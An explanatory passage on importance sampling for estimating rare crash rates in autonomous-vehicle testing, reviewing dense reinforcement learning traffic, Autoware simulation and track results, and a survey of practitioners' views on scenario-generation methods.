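A search deliberately makes failures common, so the share of its runs that fail does not measure the real failure rate. Importance sampling can correct for this if the tester knows how much the search changed each run's probability.

Suppose that in real traffic one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out late, and the car hits half of these and nobody else. The true probability of a collision is then 0.00005 per crossing. In 1,000 simulated crossings with a realistic mix of pedestrians, a tester would probably see no collision at all. Now the tester makes half of the pedestrians step out late. About 500 do so, and the car hits 250 of them. Late steps happen with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.0001, so each collision counts for only $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a collision. The estimate is

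$$\frac{250 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00005,$$

which is the right answer from a feasible number of runs. In general, if $p(x)$ is the real probability of a scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, each failure gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every kind of failure. Suppose a cyclist also appears from behind a parked van in one crossing in 5,000, and the car always hits the cyclist. The true probability of a collision is now 0.00025. A test without such cyclists still gives 0.00005, a fifth of the true value, and nothing in the results shows the error.

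Simulating cyclists very rarely is hardly better than leaving them out. If they appear in one simulated crossing in 100,000, then 99% of batches of 1,000 runs contain none and give the same low estimate. In the other 1%, a single collision has a weight of 20 and raises the estimate to about 0.02, which is 80 times too high. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar problem in a mathematical test with three separate failure regions. A search easily misses the third region, which biases the estimated probability.

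The probabilities used in the simulation also have to match the real ones. If the simulation assumes that one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out late but the real figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many runs the tester does. Warner and colleagues tried to avoid measuring such probabilities in their test of a commercial truck. They assumed the largest position errors that a safety requirement would allow, with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance ahead, rather than modelling a particular sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as in the simulation.

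That is a reasonable way to set a standard, but it doesn't give a failure rate for a real truck. The result may not be a safe upper limit either, because the model draws a new error at every step. A badly aligned sensor can be wrong by the same amount for a whole journey, and under the model such a long run of identical errors is almost impossible.

### From 190 million tests to 91,000

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses importance sampling with traffic modelled on recorded human driving. The surrounding cars usually behave as they would in ordinary traffic, but at selected moments a neural network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. If a cut-in normally has a probability of 0.001 at that moment and the network raises it to 0.2, a resulting crash gets a weight of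 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. Two such changes in one run give a weight of 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. The network intervenes rarely because changing every car's behaviour at every step would make the weights vary too much for a useful estimate of the crash rate.

Training the network was difficult because most traffic is uneventful. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Feng and colleagues then removed from the training data every step at which no crash was possible in the near future. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining "dense" data, which were less than 1% of the original.

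The main simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The simulated car crashed in 0.32% of the drives with traffic trained to be dangerous, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the dangerous traffic agreed with the rate from ordinary traffic. In ordinary traffic, estimating the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence would take about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. With the dangerous traffic, an average of 91,000 drives was enough.

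Feng and colleagues also checked the result against 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, which is an unusually thorough comparison. But at 0.158 crashes per million drives, these included only about 37 crashes, enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but too few to show much about each type of crash.

They then tested a real car, running the open-source driving system Autoware, in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With ordinary traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests.

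Members of the same group have since tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of the urban track. *TeraSim* (2025) reported a crash rate of 4.16 per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The drop from 2,000 to 1,000 is due more to the assumed human rate, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, than to the change in Autoware's crash rate.

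Before testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times, with a similar mix of crash types. Most simulations of people have much weaker evidence behind them, but this comparison still doesn't show how people would react to a car that stops for no obvious reason, as Autoware sometimes did.

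The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every other vehicle, so the crash rate also leaves out any crashes that happen because a camera misses something. Liu and colleagues name this omission and the realism of simulated people as the two main gaps between their tests and real roads.

Autoware's crash rate was also easy to measure. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulated traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, so a tester would hardly need importance sampling, which matters most for cars that seldom crash. The earlier test of Autoware on the same urban track implies only about 1.4 crashes per million tests in ordinary traffic. The two studies used different software versions, routes and traffic models, and one rate is per mile while the other is per test. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat either rate as a fixed property of Autoware.

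The individual failures are more convincing than the rate. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after planning a new path around a car that was edging in. Liu and colleagues reported this, and the developers fixed it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation. Both faults are in software that a real car would run, so they don't depend much on how realistic the simulator is.

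Liu and colleagues also drove a real car with Autoware on the track, again among virtual vehicles and with perfect information about them. It crashed in a variety of ways, as in the simulation. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but the real car still hit it. They also tested a Tesla, which relied on its own cameras, against a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms, and it passed all ten tests. Ten tests are far too few to estimate a crash rate, but they show that testers can run such scenarios on a commercial car without access to its software.

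### What practitioners found usable

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked people who develop and test automated driving at a large car company what they thought of recent research. Four of them proposed 12 open questions, and five rated their importance. The two rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5, were about end-to-end systems, in which one neural network handles everything from camera images to driving. The next highest, at 4.2, was how to show that a simulation is credible and how to deal with its differences from the real world.

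For the top two questions, Song and colleagues selected 17 papers from almost 1,400. Sixteen describe ways of generating dangerous scenarios. The researchers presented the main idea of each paper to 21 practitioners, who considered most of the methods relevant.

The practitioners especially liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, given its speed and brakes. They said improvements show up most clearly near this limit. MultiSim's simulators tended to disagree on borderline roads, which is a reason not to rely on simulator agreement alone. The practitioners also thought highly of a search that temporarily fixes the less important settings and varies the rest, and of one that uses real traffic data to control how natural and risky its scenarios are.

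The practitioners also favoured a method that designs T-shirt patterns to make a car misjudge pedestrians, because they had seen systems miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background. They were more sceptical about changing individual pixels in camera images, as they doubted that a real camera would ever record such changes.

The practitioners also had doubts about two methods that use reinforcement learning to make a car violate requirements such as a speed limit. They questioned whether the scenarios from either method were realistic, and found those from one hard to interpret. That one was the method by Haq and colleagues whose advantage over random testing disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment. But the practitioners found reinforcement learning highly relevant for coordinating several surrounding vehicles, and considered a pedestrian trained to cause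 collisions useful, though they were not using one at the time.

Some methods were attractive but too difficult to adopt. One generates videos of dangerous traffic from several cameras at once, but it requires a long chain of separate models. Another changes scenarios automatically, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its tools can't freely alter. The practitioners already estimate the probability of rare failures using methods similar to one in the review, and said these work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

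These are first impressions from one company, and Song and colleagues did not ask the practitioners to try the methods. A practitioner can judge from a presentation whether a scenario looks realistic or would fit the company's tools, but not whether one method finds more real defects than another. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing the methods.
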